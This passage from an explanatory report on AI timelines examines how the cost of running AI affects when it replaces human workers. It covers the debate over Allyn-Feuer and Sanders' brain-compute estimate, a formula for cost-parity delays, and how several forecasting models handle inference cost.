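Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, or one to ten million each time a synapse (a connection between nerve cells) fires. A top AI chip of 2023 did about 10^15 calculations a second, so matching a brain would have taken 100,000 to a million chips. They put the price at about $1 million an hour, 40,000 times the $25 threshold, and treated the gap as roughly five orders of magnitude.

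They expected better hardware to close one or two of those five orders of magnitude by 2043. The rest would have to come from AI that needs less computing than their brain estimate, and they allowed for an error of four orders in either direction. If four orders is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the chance of closing the remaining gap is 23% if it is three orders and 16% if it is four.

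The result is very sensitive to the estimate of how much computation the brain does. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith had earlier estimated about 10^15 calculations a second. At that figure, one chip renting for a few dollars an hour could have done a brain's work in 2023, and anyone with the right algorithms would already have met the cost condition.

### The replies

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote the most detailed criticism, in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version of the paper. He thought the brain estimate was far out of line with what AI could already do. AI already equaled people on many tests of perception, but if a model needed millions of calculations for every synapse firing, matching the part of the brain that handles vision should have taken millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. By the same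 conversion, GPT-3 should have behaved like a brain with about 1,000 neurons.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they did not believe this. They said AI was already far better than people at some tasks and that they expected early AGI to be expensive and uneven. Christiano then asked why a conversion that fails for vision should hold for a whole job. The exchange didn't settle that question, which is the weakest point in the cost step. The estimate could still be right for whichever valuable task is hardest for AI, but then it would be a poor guide to the cost of most work.

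Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence that good algorithms are hard to find. Christiano replied that the cars may have had too little computing power. If software needed a thousandth of the computation the paper attributes to the brain, and driving took a tenth of a brain, a car would need about 10^16 calculations a second. He estimated that the computers in existing cars performed around 10^14. If the cars had a hundredth of the computing power they needed, their failures would be weak evidence about the algorithms.

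Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* raises a separate criticism of multiplying probabilities across stages. It presents the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a forecaster who avoids confident-looking probabilities can push the chance of anything toward zero by adding stages. Ten steps at 58% each multiply to 0.4%, while ten at 90% multiply to 35%, so modest caution at every step lowers the result about 80-fold.

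Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered in a forum discussion that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, which is true, and theirs were conditional. But it is hard to adjust each probability enough for the steps before it. If researchers have already found the algorithms and made AI learn faster than people, software has advanced quickly, so cheap inference is more likely than it looks today. Raising its probability from 16% to 50% would triple the forecast to 1.2%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also said in the discussion that they had allowed for help from earlier systems, including expensive human-level AI, but that an AGI can't help build the chips needed to create it.

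Christiano objected that several of the steps aren't requirements. A war over Taiwan, for example, would make AGI harder to build but not impossible, so he thought such setbacks should be added together, with good luck in one area making up for bad luck in another. He compared the method to assuming that the sum of five random numbers can be above average only if all five are. He also thought the cost step came close to implying the conclusion by itself, since nobody can buy an hour of human-equivalent work for $25 until the algorithms exist.

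### Prices since 2023

The agents described earlier cost roughly $4 to $18 an hour, below the $25 threshold, but the condition remains unmet because they can't do nearly all valuable tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $10.91 an hour while breaking into a simulated company network, which few people can do. Even if none of that price were profit, it would rent fewer than six chips at the earlier estimate of $1.94 per chip-hour. Those chips would perform very roughly 10^16 calculations a second, about a ten-thousandth of the paper's lower estimate for a brain. The remaining human abilities might need far more computing, but nothing in the prices so far suggests they need 10,000 times more.

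The paper's hardware assumption, a 10- to 100-fold gain over 20 years, also looks cautious. That is 12% to 26% a year, but performance per dollar has been improving by about 30% a year, which would give a 190-fold gain over 20 years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.2-fold yearly gain to better algorithms. At that rate, software alone would cut the computing needed for a given test score about 33-fold in three years.

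### The delay formula

Suppose the first AI able to do a job costs *R* times what the worker costs, and its price then falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the ratio is *R*/*g*^*t*. It reaches 1 when *g*^*t* equals *R*, so

delay in years = ln *R* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *R* is below 1 at the start, AI is already cheaper when it first becomes able to do the job, and the delay is zero.

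The table uses three earlier rates: Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, the 5-fold low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, and Zhu's fall of about 40% a year (0.51 in logs).

| Starting cost ratio (*R*) | 13-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 9.0 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 13.5 years |
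| 40,000 | 4.1 years | 6.6 years | 20.8 years |

The last row is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own gap. Starting from $1 million an hour in mid-2023, the price would reach $25 in 2027 at the fastest rate, at about the start of 2030 at the middle one, and in 2044 at the slowest. So even their very high starting price misses 2043 only if prices fall slowly. (These rates describe abilities that are already on sale. Nobody can tune a system that doesn't exist, but better chips and general improvements in software would still lower its eventual cost.)

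Because the formula takes the logarithm of *R*, errors in the starting cost matter much less than errors in the rate at which costs fall. Doubling *R* adds about three months to the delay if costs fall 13-fold a year, five months if they fall 5-fold and 16 months if they fall 40%. The 95% interval around Zhu's estimate of the rate runs from 0.11 to 0.89 a year, which for an *R* of 10 gives delays from 21 years down to 2.6.

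The formula can also give a positive delay when nobody has lost any time. Suppose an affordable AI accountant will arrive in January 2030 whatever happens. If a laboratory spends 100 times an accountant's pay to get the same work out of a weaker model in early 2028, *R* is 100 and the formula gives a delay of almost two years. But the affordable system still arrives in 2030, and the extra spending only brings forward the demonstration. Cost therefore delays replacement relative to the first expensive demonstration, but not necessarily relative to a forecast that assumed ordinary budgets.

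### A falling rate, scarce chips and people's time

The formula assumes that *g* is constant, but in Roodman and Bye's data it drops from 75 for a newly reached level of performance to 4.7 two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those points and then stays at 4.7-fold a year, an *R* of 10 takes about seven months to disappear instead of 11. An *R* of 1,000 still takes 2.7 years, and 40,000 takes 5.1 years instead of 4.1. A slowing rate shortens the delay for small gaps and lengthens it for very large ones. Those longer delays could grow further if the ability can't be reproduced in a small model, because the early, steep fall in cost might then never happen.

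A shortage of computing capacity can also delay deployment. Suppose that when AI reaches parity for a kind of work, the world's chips can do only a tenth of the jobs involved. Employers will bid up the price of computing until it is close to the wage. If capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold a year, there will be enough for all the jobs in 18 months. If better algorithms also let each chip do 3.2 times as much work every year, the wait falls to ten months. Some of that wait overlaps with the fall in price, so adding the two delays would overstate the total.

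Checking changes the target that inference has to reach. If a person would do a task for *W*, the AI succeeds with probability *p* and each check costs *v*, then a run has to cost no more than *pW* − *v*, and

delay = ln(first run's cost / (*pW* − *v*)) / ln *g*

The $240 task from the beginning had a 50% success rate and a $30 check, so AI reached parity at $90 a run. If the first capable system costs $2,400 a run, *R* is 10, but the price has to fall almost 27-fold. That takes 1.3 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, or 6.4 years at Zhu's rate. Without failures and checking, it would take 0.9 years at the 13-fold rate. With a $110 check, a run can cost only $10, and the wait at the 13-fold rate is 2.1 years. With a $120 check, the firm would break even only if tokens were free, so the wait never ends unless the AI's work gets better or easier to check.

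The formula also leaves out the adoption lag. Part of that lag can overlap with the wait for cost parity, because a firm that sees the price falling can reorganize its records and procedures before AI is worth buying.

### Running cost in forecasting models

Most forecasting models include the cost of running AI, but it seldom does much to their dates.

The biological anchors framework, which Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy in 2020, bases its date for transformative AI on when a developer can afford to train a transformative model. It uses an estimate of the brain's computation to determine how big the model has to be, and the model's size to determine how much training it needs. A higher estimate of the cost of running AI therefore pushes the date back by raising the cost of training. The framework doesn't add a separate delay for the trained model to become cheaper than a worker.

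Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended Cotra's framework to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. The estimate was about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Running cost affects when AI reaches these milestones, because AI can "readily" automate a task only if it is good enough and there is enough computing to run a copy for every person who does it, according to the report on Open Philanthropy's site.

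The second condition rarely binds in Davidson's default case, where training an AI that can do everything takes 10^36 calculations and running one copy takes roughly 10^16 a second. The computing used for training could run about 3 trillion copies for a year. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, as in Ord's example of human-level ability reached through inference, the same amount could still run about 30 billion, several times the world's population.

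That comfort depends entirely on the enormous training requirement. If training took only 10^28 calculations and running a copy still took 10^16 a second, the same calculation would give only about 30,000 copies. A model trained with so little computing would probably be smaller and need less computing to run. But if it made up for its size by reasoning at great length, AI could do the work long before there were enough chips to do much of it. Davidson's framework allows for Ord's worry, but its default numbers make it unimportant.

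Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), treats running cost as a limit on quantity. For each task,

digital workers = computing allocated to the task / computing that one worker's output requires

and harder tasks require more computing both to train for and to run. If firms devote 10^22 calculations a second to bookkeeping and a bookkeeper's work takes 10^15, they have 10 million digital bookkeepers. If the work takes 10^17, they have 100,000. An expensive ability therefore starts replacing people on a small scale and spreads as computing grows. That is more realistic than a single date of parity, since employers with the highest wages or the most urgent work would buy first.

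Only the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has turned running cost into an explicit number of months. Its *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. That standard is far above parity with humans, since the company must be able to use 5% of its computing to run 30 agents for every human research engineer it employs, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

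One method adds up the gaps between AI that does well on a benchmark of AI research and a superhuman coder. One of these gaps is the step from human cost and speed to agents that are 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster. The right-hand column applies the delay formula only to the 30-fold drop in price.

| Forecaster | Median gap for cost and speed | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
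| Lifland | 6.9 months | 1 to 48 | 370-fold |
| Jurkovic | 6 months | 1 to 36 | 900-fold |
| FutureSearch (two professional forecasters) | 13.5 months | 4.5 to 36 | 21-fold |

The median gaps for cost and speed make up a sixth to a fifth of the sum of all the gaps. The first two are short because they are based on prices falling as fast as the steepest declines Epoch AI had measured at the time. A 30-fold fall in price takes 16 months at a rate of 13-fold a year and 25 months at 5-fold. Using those rates would have made the forecasts roughly one or two years later, before allowing for AI speeding up its own development. The wide intervals cover most of that difference.

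Lifland and Jurkovic's other method extends METR's time horizons. In this method, they cut the cost and speed gap to four months because METR's agents were already about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task and perhaps five to ten times cheaper on average. They also required AI to finish tasks at least as cheaply and quickly as a person, and noted that this requirement didn't change METR's results.

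Later versions put less emphasis on cost. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved full automation of coding back by three to five years. The group attributed this mainly to a smaller expected boost from AI before full automation. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI to code. One method tracks coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up those engineers. If the uplift is 2 today and its excess over 1 doubles every five months, the company reaches the target of 20 after 21 months, in about May 2028.

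This method doesn't account for cost separately, and it may not need to. Agents too expensive to use wouldn't speed anybody up, so the measured uplift already reflects what the laboratories are willing to spend. But the laboratories are willing to spend far more than most employers. The forecast also assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible, so an insurer can't use it to predict when AI will be worth buying for its claims department.

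### When cost sets the date and when ability does

On the tasks in METR's data, successful runs cost about 3% of what a person would. Cost would delay deployment only if this ratio were more than 33 times as high for the first system able to do a whole job. A one-year delay would require a 430-fold increase if prices fall 13-fold a year, or a 56-fold increase if they fall 40% a year. If METR's contractors take much longer than experienced staff, the true ratio could be as high as 54%, and a threefold increase would then be enough to cause a one-year delay with prices falling 40% a year.

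A jump of that size is possible where a buyer can get better performance by spending more. Suppose a model can do a job only if it makes 1,000 attempts at each piece of work, at 3% of the human price each, and an automatic test picks out the good one. Then *R* is 30, and cost parity comes 1.3 years later if prices fall 13-fold a year, or 6.7 years later if they fall 40% a year. The delay is longest in badly paid jobs, where *R* is higher for the same inference cost, and for abilities that developers can't transfer to smaller models. Scarce chips also cause delays when many employers want the same kind of work at once.

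The formula can't give a date if the model can't do acceptable work at any budget, or if checking the work takes as long as doing it. In either case, the firm has to wait for a more capable or more reliable model.

Workers get more warning if cost sets the date than if ability does. In the first case, somebody will do the job with AI when it is still clearly uneconomic, and workers in that occupation can then estimate from *R* and *g* roughly how long until AI is cheaper than they are. If ability sets the date, the first AI that does the job well enough may already be cheaper.
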